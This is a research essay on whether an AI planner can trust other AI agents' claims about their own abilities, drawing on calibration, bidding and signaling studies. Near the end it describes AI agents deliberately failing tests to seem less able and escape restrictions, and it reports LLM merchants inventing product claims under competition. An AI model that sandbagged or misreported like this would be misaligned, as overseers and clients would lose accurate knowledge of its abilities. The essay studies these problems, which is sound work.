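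For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 points on repairs that didn't. Someone who knew the true success rate could have got the same benefit by subtracting about 12 points from every ordinary estimate. Using past results to convert the model's stated confidence into actual success rates worked far better, reducing the average gap between confidence and results to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug search.

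The other two models seem to have found some real faults. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 on good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These differences could be chance, since the sample contains only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude. In one case where the search helped, a one-line repair was supposed to make a library website display a new identifier. The ordinary assessor gave the repair, which failed, an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting assessor followed the data further, saw that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

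A planner could therefore ask a counterpart what might be wrong with its result before asking how confident it is. The answer may include a fault that the planner can check, whereas a lower confidence score alone could be only a change of tone.

### When the tasks are easier

Five of the six models in *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) underestimated their own abilities, unlike the models discussed so far, which all overrated themselves. The paper examines whether AI agents could bid for work in a market, which requires each agent to estimate its chance of success and its costs. It uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of software repairs.

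| Model | Average forecast | Tasks solved | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Only Gemini was overconfident. The most likely reason is that stated confidence varies much less than difficulty does. Average confidence in this table ranges from 61% to 93%. It was 61% to 77% in Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviews of finished work and 62% in the forecasts for the open conjectures, although actual success in the three experiments ranged from 10% to 81%. A model whose stated confidence is around 70% on most tasks will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line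 tasks, shows the same pattern within individual models, which lowered their forecasts on the harder of two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell.

The scaffold may also have played a part. Fradkin and Krishnan took the success rates from runs where the model could test and revise its code, but the forecasting prompt asked only about completing the task "in one attempt". On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% with tools for testing and revising, and 48% in a simpler scaffold without them. A forecast of 63% is too low with the tools and too high without them, so it is hard to judge whether a self-report is right unless it specifies the scaffold.

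All six models also underestimated how much text they would have to process, which determines the cost. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 15,000 and used 36,000.

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. In each simulated auction, one model faced a random price between nothing and $1, and took the job if the price was at least as high as its bid. A failure cost $2. The bid was the payment at which the model would expect to break even:

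bid = [token cost + 2 × (1 − p)] / p,

where p is the model's forecast of its own success. Ignoring token costs, a forecast of 93% leads to a bid of about $0.15, which most prices exceed. A forecast of 63% leads to a bid of $1.17, which no price on offer could meet. Any forecast below two thirds shuts the model out. Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved exactly the same share of tasks, yet Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task on average, when perfect knowledge of which tasks it could solve would have earned it 38.5 cents.

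The models also bid against one another for the 50 shared tasks and attempted the ones they won. In the first run they solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone. Fradkin and Krishnan then reran the bidding and compared it with a version in which a single model read the task descriptions and assigned each task. The models solved 27 tasks under assignment and 23 under bidding, partly because Gemini kept winning tasks with confident bids and then failing at them. But the bidding score fell from 29 to 23 between two nominally identical runs, so a difference of four tasks proves little. The simulated auctions are better evidence, and they show how allocating tasks by taking forecasts at face value can favor the most confident system.

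### Learning from past results

A system might give better forecasts if it knew how its earlier ones had turned out. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the model could decline. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could do, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. The researchers showed the model the outcome of every contract it had accepted and told it in the prompt that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

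All the models remained overconfident, forecasting success rates above 50% even after failing about half the time. Some models' decisions still improved a lot. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made roughly zero profit.

Sonnet got no better at telling which contracts it could do, but a model can earn more without that improvement by accepting fewer contracts. Suppose a model ranks 100 contracts by confidence and can do 30 of the top 50. It breaks even if it accepts all 100 but makes $10 if it accepts only the top 50. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, with some aversion to risk, so the forecasts were mostly what limited them. The contracts may have been unusually easy to sort, because nearly all came from tasks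 that every model had solved or every model had failed.

In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its record, with its success rate on the other tasks, its average forecast and how far it usually underestimated its token use. The average forecast across the six models rose from 73% to 81%, against a true success rate of 79%, and the average gap between confidence and results fell from about 11 points to 6. But average profit in the simulated auctions fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2. The researchers explain that a bidder can be "right on average and still useless for allocation". The summary described each model's overall performance but gave it very little information about whether it could do a particular task.

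Training can make a model's self-reports more accurate than prompting can. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained small Qwen models to state, at each step of a long task, how likely they were to succeed at it. One part of the reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model earns the most from this part, on average, by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns an average of 0.84, while stating 90% earns 0.35.

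In ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household chores, the average gap between confidence and results fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed. The agent also got better at giving its successes higher confidence than its failures. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward, while the success rate stayed at about 20%.

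Hathidara then tested what the agent had learned by having it attempt each task several times. The agent had become better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It had not become better at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart, although a second game, TextWorld, showed some improvement in this early on. So even a counterpart with this training might tell the planner which kinds of reconciliation it finds hard, yet not notice that today's reconciliation has gone wrong. Both games are also far simpler than most office work, so a forecasting skill learned in one may not carry over to accounts.

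### Whether stronger models forecast better

If more capable systems were also better at judging their own abilities, a less capable AI would have some reason to believe a stronger one's claims about itself. The evidence that they are better is mixed. On the short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at judging themselves. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, though most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. On the longer tasks, the models that solved more were generally no better at predicting which ones they would solve.

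*Blind Spots*, by contrast, found less overestimation in the larger model on one set of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, while two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. However, a model that solves more tasks has less room to overestimate. If two models both estimate an 80% success rate, and one solves 65% of the tasks while the other solves 45%, the stronger one looks better calibrated even if it has no better information about its own abilities. This may explain some of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the smaller models.

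A planner should therefore not assume that a more capable system judges its own abilities more accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open problems in mathematics but overestimated its success rate by a factor of six.

### Whether a system knows more about itself than an outsider could

People usually accept what others say about their own thoughts, because nobody else can observe those thoughts directly. If AI systems had similar private access to their abilities, their self-reports would contain information a listener could not get any other way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this kind of access. Under its definition, a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

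Song and colleagues applied the test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then report whether their temperature was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and models that had written a factual one reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its text.

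*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined some of the more positive results. In one well-known experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude models while they ran, and the models sometimes correctly reported that something had been done to them. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which the prompt was strange but the internal activity was not altered. The models often reported tampering in that condition too, which suggests that they were noticing something unusual rather than observing their own internal activity.

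Neither result is much evidence about whether AI systems can report their abilities accurately. A system could be unable to report its temperature and still know that it is bad at long division, just as people can know they are bad at chess without knowing what their neurons are doing. It could also report its temperature correctly and be wrong about its long division. Singh and colleagues also discuss work by Felix Binder and others, who found that after special training, models could predict their own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model could. This is closer to knowing one's abilities, but predicting what one would answer is different from predicting whether the answer would be right.

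*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports two experiments that trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers on a broad exam were correct. The predictor's strength mattered more than whether it was judging itself. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting when Llama was right. In another version, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's results.

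*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found a small exception. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. They trained other probes to predict the same thing from a different model's activity on the same question. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the three models were right or wrong together on about 75% to 80% of questions, so questions that were hard for one were usually hard for the others. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics.

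That difference makes sense if models store different facts but find much the same mathematics difficult. A model may hold some trace of whether it remembers a particular fact, and other models can't access that trace. Whether a model can solve an equation depends more on the equation, which other models can also read. Reconciling accounts seems closer to the mathematics, though nobody has tested it this way. The three models were also small, and the experiment measured what a probe could extract from them, which the models themselves might fail to put into words.

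These results do not mean that the planner could judge a counterpart as well as the counterpart judges itself. The outside predictors were about as capable as the models they judged, and they had learned from many examples marked right or wrong. The planner may be weaker and has no such examples on first contact. The counterpart may also know things that the planner doesn't, such as which tools its scaffold provides. A third party with a good record of the counterpart's results could probably predict its success on new accounting jobs about as well as the counterpart itself could.

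Asking another AI system for its opinion is less promising. When Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models in advance whether the same tasks would succeed, the models agreed 87% of the time, mostly because they were all overconfident. Only 13% of their shared predictions were right.

### How far to trust a forecast

When a task is hard, the planner should expect a counterpart's stated chance of success to be much too high. In Kaddour and colleagues' reviews of finished work, actual success was between 29% and 48% of the stated figure, and for the open conjectures it was 17%. But these ratios can't serve as a general rule. Applying even the mildest would have cut GPT-5.2's average forecast on the easier repairs from 63% to 30%, when the model solved 81%. The planner needs to adjust each forecast based on how often the counterpart succeeded after making similar forecasts on tasks of similar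 difficulty. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself a 70–79% chance of success on an open conjecture, it succeeded about 18% of the time.

Few of these models had anything to gain by exaggerating their abilities, but an AI competing for paid work often does, so it may be right to discount its claims more.

A counterpart's ranking of its tasks is more useful than the percentages it gives, provided that its past rankings beat chance (an AUROC above 0.5). Suppose a user could pursue only 17 of the 87 conjectures. A random 17 would include about two that the model could solve, while the 17 with the highest forecasts included four. That is still only 24%, so a good ranking can show which tasks to hand over first but not whether any are worth handing over.

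*Beyond Confidence (2026)* compares several kinds of self-assessment and finds that a model's ratings of the effort a task needs, or of its own ability to do it, usually predict failure better than its stated confidence. Using the best of these ratings instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points out of 100 on average. So it may help the planner to ask the counterpart which reconciliations will take the most work, and then keep those for itself or check them most carefully.

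A ranking of this kind holds only within one system. On the same 93 repairs, Gemini's forecasts of its own success averaged 93% and GPT-5.2's averaged 63%, but each solved 75. A planner that chose between two such agents in its registry by picking the more confident one would not have had more of these repairs solved.

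## When does a counterpart gain by misstating its ability?

A counterpart may misjudge its ability, but it or the provider that writes its card and instructions may also misstate that ability on purpose. What the planner can learn from a self-report therefore depends on what the counterpart or the provider would gain by making the same report if it were false.

### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. In their model, the speaker reveals only a range containing the truth, and messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

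Suppose counterparts' accounting skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the planner wants to match the difficulty of each one's work to its skill. Each counterpart would prefer work 10 points harder than that, because harder work pays better, and it dislikes work that is too easy as much as work that is too hard. If the planner believed the exact figures counterparts reported, each would add 10 to its own. The planner would learn to subtract 10, the counterparts would add more, and soon the planner could learn nothing about their skill from the figures.

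A vaguer report can survive. Let counterparts below 30 call themselves junior and the rest senior, and let the planner give each group work at its average skill, which is 15 for juniors and 65 for seniors. A counterpart with a skill of 29 would like work at 39. That is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so it does best to call itself junior, which is true. One with a skill of 31 would like work at 41 and does best to call itself senior. With a gap of 10 points between what the two sides want, two groups is the most that can last. A gap of 5 allows three groups, and at 25 or more the labels tell the planner nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that equilibria of this kind exist, and supplied a correct one.)

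*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticises economists for assuming in some work that talk generally leads to good outcomes and in other work that nobody should ever believe it. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* describes talk that can inform. Employers in a large online labour market could state, for free, how much they were willing to pay for more experienced workers. Job-seekers could use this to decide where to apply and what wage to ask for, so an employer who exaggerated risked paying more for experience it did not need. In the paper's model, such messages can separate employers who want experience from those who do not.

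By the same reasoning, the planner could often believe a counterpart that says it is better at small ledgers than large ones, if both pay the same and it only wants the jobs that suit it. "I am able" is different when the counterpart earns a fee for every job, even those it gets wrong, because able and unable counterparts then both want the planner to believe it. If very few unable counterparts made that claim, the planner would be right to delegate based on it. But then other unable counterparts could get work by making it too, and it would soon stop being persuasive.

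### The market for lemons

False claims can also drive out agents that deserve to be believed. Mittal takes this argument from the economist George Akerlof, who made it in 1970 about the market for "lemons", an American word for bad used cars.

Suppose three accounting agents do work worth $9, $6 and $3 a job to a client, and cost their providers $8, $5 and $2 a job to run. All three are worth hiring. But clients who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $6. The best agent loses money at that price, so its provider withdraws it. The remaining two are worth $4.50 on average, which is less than the $5 the middle agent costs to run, so its provider withdraws it too. Only the worst agent remains, and clients will pay at most $3 a job for it.

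In Mittal's model, one type of provider has an agent with reliability r_H and the other has an agent with a lower reliability r_L. Each provider knows its own type, but callers see only its advertisement. A provider gets more fees or more work when callers think its agent is more reliable. Advertisements are free and nobody checks them.

By Mittal's first theorem, no advertisement can then separate the two types. The proof is by contradiction. If callers thought better of agents advertised as "expert" than of agents advertised as "competent", any provider using "competent" could switch at no cost and earn more. Providers would therefore switch, and the difference in what callers believe could not last. The same argument applies to advertisements that give exact success rates, because a provider can type 0.92 as easily as 0.55. Callers can therefore judge an agent only by the average ability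 of all advertised agents.

If providers could pay to make their agents more reliable, one that did so would earn the same as before, because callers would still judge its agent by the average. So no provider would pay, and reliability across the market would fall to r_L. The provider of an able agent would also leave the market if it could earn more elsewhere than callers pay for an average agent, as happened with the best accounting agent.

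The theorem depends on every provider wanting callers to think as highly of its agent as possible, whatever the agent's real ability. This fits a provider that earns a fee for every job fairly well. It fits less well if the provider loses money or future clients when a job fails, and Mittal's remedy is to create such losses.

### Making a false claim expensive

*Signaling Games* (2007) describes the best-known example of a claim that people can believe because it is hard to make. In a model by Michael Spence, an employer can see how much education a worker has but not how able she is. An able worker invests in education to distinguish herself from less able ones. This can work even if the education teaches nothing useful to the job, as long as education is harder for the less able.

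Mittal's second theorem applies this to agents. Suppose a provider earns $900 a month if callers believe its agent is able and $500 if they believe it is not. An able agent can earn a credential by passing a test that costs its provider $100. For an agent that is not able, the credential costs $100 plus an extra amount c, perhaps for repeated attempts or for hiring a better system to take the test. Its provider then keeps $800 − c if it fakes the credential and $500 if it is honest, so faking is less profitable than honesty once c exceeds $300. The able agent's provider keeps $800 after paying for the test, which is $300 more than it would earn if callers believed its agent was not able.

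In general, if g is the gain from passing for able and c_H is what the credential costs an able agent, the types separate when

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H.

The first condition ensures that able agents gain from getting the credential, and the second ensures that other agents don't gain from faking it. If able agents lose nothing by taking the test, the second condition is that c must exceed g. Callers must also take the credential into account, because no agent would get one that callers ignored. Mittal rules out that outcome with a standard argument. When faking brings no gain, only an able agent could benefit from getting the credential, so a caller who sees one has good reason to believe it.

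Reputation can supply much of the cost. Mittal estimates the future earnings that a false claim puts at risk as roughly

[δ / (1 − δ)] × p × g,

where p is the chance per period that callers catch the false claim, and δ is how much the provider values next period's earnings relative to this period's. If p is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, a false claim puts 1.8 times its gain at risk. If δ is 0.5, because the provider expects to leave the market soon, the loss is only a fifth of the gain. An agent that can register again under a new name may lose nothing at all.

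Mittal also ran a simulation, without language models, in which providers repeatedly choose whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise, revising both choices to earn more. Mittal set reliability at 0.55 for providers that did not invest and 0.92 for those that did, and set the gain from a false claim at the difference, 0.37. Half the providers had invested at the start. When advertisements were free and unchecked, the reliability that callers obtained fell to 0.55 within a few rounds. With a faking cost of 1.5 times the gain, it stayed near 0.92, and 58% of providers ended up investing. When Mittal varied the faking cost, most providers overclaimed if it was just below the gain, and almost none did if it was above.

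The simulated providers follow the theorems' own assumptions, so this result confirms that the program agrees with the proofs. As Mittal acknowledges, it does not show how large the effects would be among real agents. The assumptions also leave out Mittal's main worry elsewhere in the paper, an agent that sincerely overrates itself, because the providers in the theorems know exactly how good their agents are. A provider that wrongly believes its agent is able will expect no trouble with the test, so the test will not deter it from claiming ability, though it could still expose the mistake.

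### How AI merchants describe their goods

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed how real language models behave when false claims are profitable, though the claims were about goods for sale, not the models' own abilities. They built a simulated market from real brand catalogues, with AI merchants competing to sell similar products. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. Any attribute the merchant added counted as an invention if the full product record did not support it.

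Between 63% and 80% of the attributes that the merchants added under competitive pressure were invented, even when they were instructed to be honest. The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about damage to the merchant's reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. Inventing attributes also helped merchants win buyers, since language models acting as buyers chose a listing with a single invented feature over the honest one at least 80% of the time.

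Some of these inventions may be guesses by models that had seen an incomplete record. But merchants invented very little when their product had no close rival and much more when many of them sold the same thing, which suggests that competition was a major cause.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for invention. Misled buyers complained, complaints lowered the merchant's star rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. In Mittal's model, this penalty should be enough to deter invention if the loss is large, but on its own it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They invented less only when, after their rating fell, they also saw a short note telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the merchants also kept this note in memory, the rate of invention was about 60 percentage points lower than with no penalty for two of the models, and 17 and 34 points lower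 for the other two.

The researchers interpret this as self-interest, since the note never mentioned honesty and merchants that faced no penalty kept making false claims. However, those merchants never saw the note. When a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty, so the wording may explain part of the effect. Either way, these models did not connect lost sales with false claims unless something prompted them to, so a penalty that would deter Mittal's providers might not deter a similar agent.

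Penalties can also fall on honest sellers, because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. A penalty proportional to complaints left honest merchants with 91% of their normal sales, while one that counted only complaints above the usual level didn't reduce their sales. An able accounting agent would have a similar problem, because it still gets 8% of reconciliations wrong.

The study tested four older models, and nobody has run the same experiment with agents describing their own skills. An invented skill might be easier to expose than an invented material or certificate, because the client can sometimes see whether the job went well. But agents have much the same incentive to invent skills, so the study gives the planner a reason to expect many false claims in a crowded registry.

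### What silence shows

A counterpart with good evidence of its ability would normally want to show it, so a planner may learn something when the counterpart shows none. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a kind of model that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose there are equal numbers of agents with success rates of 95%, 85%, 65% and 55%. Each can prove its rate for free, and clients pay $1 for each percentage point of success they expect. If no agent proves its rate, clients expect the average, 75%, and pay everyone $75. The 95% and 85% agents therefore prove their rates to earn more. The silent agents now average 60%, so a 65% agent gains $5 by proving its rate too. Only the 55% agents are left, so clients can infer the success rate of any agent that stays silent.

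The argument requires that every speaker can easily prove its ability. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) cites earlier economists on two ways this can fail. Disclosure may be costly, as in work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia, or the listener may not know whether the speaker has anything to disclose, as in work by Dye and by Jung and Kwon. The same four kinds of agent can illustrate both.

| Conditions for proof | Agents that prove their rate | Average rate of the silent agents |
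|---|---|---|
| Free, and all can provide it | 95%, 85% and 65% | 55% |
| Costs $8 | 95% and 85% | 60% |
| Free, but only half of each type can provide it | The 95% and 85% agents that can | 70% |

When proof costs $8, the 65% agents stay silent because they would spend $8 to raise their fee from $60 to $65. When half the agents cannot prove their rate, perhaps because their past clients' accounts are confidential, a silent agent might be an excellent one that lacks records. Clients therefore pay silent agents $70, and the 65% agents that could prove their rate stay silent too, since proof would earn them only $65.

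Since A2A cards have no standard field for a success rate, the planner should not infer much from its absence. It can infer more from a refusal if it has offered a short, free test that any able agent could take at once. Even then, an able counterpart might refuse because the test would reveal something it wants to keep secret, and this matters most when the two are rivals.

### Claims of strength in a bargain

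A counterpart may claim to be more capable so that the planner gives way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon studied such claims between states. Wars are costly, so two states that know how a war would probably end could both do better by agreeing on terms that reflect the likely result. Fearon argues that one reason rational leaders sometimes fail to do so is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it.

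Suppose the planner and a counterpart both want a contract worth 100. They can divide it, or each can spend 10 on a bid to win all of it. The planner's expected gain from competing is 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 if the counterpart would win 90% of the time, and 40 if it would win half the time. Competing wastes 20 in total, so assume that two sides who know the odds agree to divide the contract and share the 20 they save equally.

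| | Counterpart wins 90% | Counterpart wins 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's average from competing | 0 | 40 |
| Counterpart's average from competing | 80 | 40 |
| Planner's share by agreement | 10 | 50 |
| Counterpart's share by agreement | 90 | 50 |

The weaker type of counterpart gets 50 if the planner knows the truth and 90 if the planner takes it for the stronger type, so it can gain up to 40 by bluffing. Fearon shows that when an announcement carries no penalty, as here, it should not affect the other side's demands at all. If one particular announcement did bring better terms, every type would make it, and the other side would learn nothing from it.

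Suppose every counterpart claims to be the stronger type, but only 20% are. A planner that knew each counterpart's true type would average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42. A planner that always yields to the claim gets 10 every time. One that always competes averages 32, but every encounter wastes 20 in total, of which the planner loses 10. Always yielding is better for the planner than always competing only when more than 75% of the counterparts making the claim are telling the truth.

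The planner can do better than both by offering everyone an even split and competing only with those that refuse. The weaker type accepts, because 50 is more than the 40 it would get by competing. The stronger type refuses, because it expects 80. The planner averages 40, only 2 less than if it had known which type it faced. A refusal is informative because the weaker type would lose 10 by refusing, but only if the planner will compete after a refusal. If counterparts expect it to back down, the weaker ones will refuse too. States face the same choice in Fearon's model, and a state that is unsure how much a war would hurt its opponent often does best to make demands that carry some risk of war.

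Treating every claim as a bluff can be disastrous when some are true. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight, and the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a believable signal must be one that a less determined or less capable state would not want to send, such as mobilising troops. But such signals can themselves make war more likely.

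Bargaining can also fail when nobody is bluffing. If a counterpart sincerely but wrongly expects to win 90% of the time and the planner correctly expects an even contest, the counterpart will demand at least 80 and the planner at least 40, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon holds that fully rational parties with the same information would agree about the odds, but two AI systems that misjudge their own abilities might not.

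### Proof that would give something away

Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about the two armies. If Russia had known this, it might have offered better terms. But Russia had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

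The stronger counterpart in the contract example could be in the same position. Suppose it can prove its strength only by showing the planner how it prepares its bids, and the planner could then copy the method and win half the time. If the counterpart proved its strength, it would get an even split of 50 instead of the 80 it can get by competing. It therefore stays silent even though it is strong, and a planner that applied Grossman and Milgrom's argument would wrongly conclude that it is weak.

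DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose making disclosure conditional. In their main example, a strong country could prove its strength by letting in foreign inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. If the strong country could only disclose unconditionally, it would refuse, and the two would fight. Under the proposal, each side instead acts through a computer program that can examine the other side's program. A program discloses its side's secret only if the other program would also disclose and keep to an agreed deal. Otherwise, it withholds the secret and takes whatever action hurts the other side most.

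In the contract example, the counterpart would reveal its method only to a planner whose program accepted a share of 10 and could not use the method to compete. The counterpart would get 90 instead of 80, and the planner 10 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable division, including any efficient one, can be stable in this way if it gives each side an expected payoff at least as high as that side could get while the other was punishing it.

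If each program waited to find out what the other would do, neither would ever finish. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, both programs cooperate without checking on a small, random fraction of occasions, using a shared random signal so that they do it together. This ends the chain of checks but leaves each program slightly open to exploitation.

It is harder for an agent to show that the program it displays is the one that controls its behaviour. The displayed code might also contain the agent's secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where they could read each other's code and report only their decisions. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the environment would delete everything inside it.

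They acknowledge that no current AI system is transparent enough for the scheme. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. The problem is worse for a weaker system, which would have to find a commitment that may be spread across billions of numbers in a neural network more complex than itself.

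### Gaining by seeming less able

A counterpart sometimes gains by understating its ability. Fearon notes that states may conceal their strength to protect a surprise attack or to avoid looking like the aggressor. An AI system might understate its ability to avoid extra work, to charge for more hours than a job needs, or to escape restrictions placed on more capable systems. In the contract example, a strong counterpart that the planner took for weak would get worse terms in any agreement. It would gain only if the planner also became careless, for instance by putting less effort into its own bid. A counterpart tends to gain from understatement when the listener's caution would hurt it more than the listener's respect would help it.

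A test that exposes exaggeration may not expose understatement. Mittal's second theorem works because the test is hard to pass without the skill, but an agent with the skill can fail it without effort. Suppose the planner sets ten reconciliations with known answers, and a counterpart that would normally get nine right makes mistakes in four of them on purpose. It then looks like an agent with a 55% success rate. If it had a reason to seem weak, the planner has learned very little from its score, although nine correct answers would have been good evidence of skill.

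Grossman and Milgrom's argument does not help here either, because an agent that lacks a skill can offer only failed attempts as evidence, and a more capable agent could fail on purpose.

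## How do present AI agents treat a counterpart presented as more capable?

A false claim of ability benefits the claimant only if listeners act on it. Several recent experiments measure how readily language models give up their own answer when a partner appears to be senior, expert or otherwise better placed to judge. Most test whether models defer to a partner's answers to questions, not whether they believe its claims about its own abilities, so they bear only indirectly on the planner's problem.

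### Senior and junior partners

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, adapted a 1972 experiment in which people judged ambiguous shapes, learned their partner's rank and answer, and could then change their own answers. In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and separately rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of its partner, along with the partner's rating, and gave a final rating. Barkett counted how often a model's rating moved towards its partner's by more than 0.01, over about 500 pairs in each condition.

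| First model and second model | Titles | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
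| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |

Titles clearly mattered between identical models, but the prompts that made one model the team leader and the other a trainee also stated whose judgement took precedence. In an earlier pilot that gave only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, the gap between the partners was 6 percentage points, small enough to be chance. Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following an instruction about how to weigh the two ratings. A junior model can follow such an instruction without believing that its partner is any better at rating reviews.

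The mixed pairs give little evidence that models defer to a partner because they sense it is more capable. GPT-3.5-turbo moved towards its stronger partner's number in roughly three quarters of trials, whatever its title, and Barkett suggests that it had some implicit sense of the difference in ability. But the prompts never named the partner's model. GPT-3.5-turbo saw only a single number and a list of credentials, or in one condition no description at all. GPT-4.1-nano also moved towards its weaker partner about 76% of the time, unless the prompt made it the senior. If the models had sensed which of them was stronger, GPT-4.1-nano should have kept its own answer more often.

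Barkett's counting method may explain part of the pattern. A model that starts with the same rating as its partner cannot move closer to it, and two copies of one model probably agree exactly more often than two different models do. GPT-3.5-turbo may also revise a lot with any partner. Barkett did not pair it with a copy of itself, which would have helped to test this. Models differ in how easily they change their answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed models six simulated peers who all said they were unsure. Mistral-7B still changed 44% of its answers, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 7%.

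Both of Barkett's models are small or old by current standards, and the final prompt encouraged revision with the statement that many raters find their partner's judgement helpful. The exact score for a film review is a matter of opinion, and Barkett did not measure accuracy, so we cannot know from this experiment whether the models' revisions improved their ratings.

### Human experts and other language models

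Researchers can use questions with known answers to check whether following a source helps. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes-or-no questions. A third were about short passages, a third needed several steps of reasoning, and a third asked for moral judgements. The prompt added that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right half the time, whichever group it was attributed to.

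The table gives the models' error rates when nine sources endorsed the wrong answer. The last column gives the range of error rates across the four models without advice.

| Questions | Nine experts wrong | Nine other language models wrong | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

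On the passages, nine mistaken language models raised the error rate by about 5 points, while nine mistaken experts raised it by about 25. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

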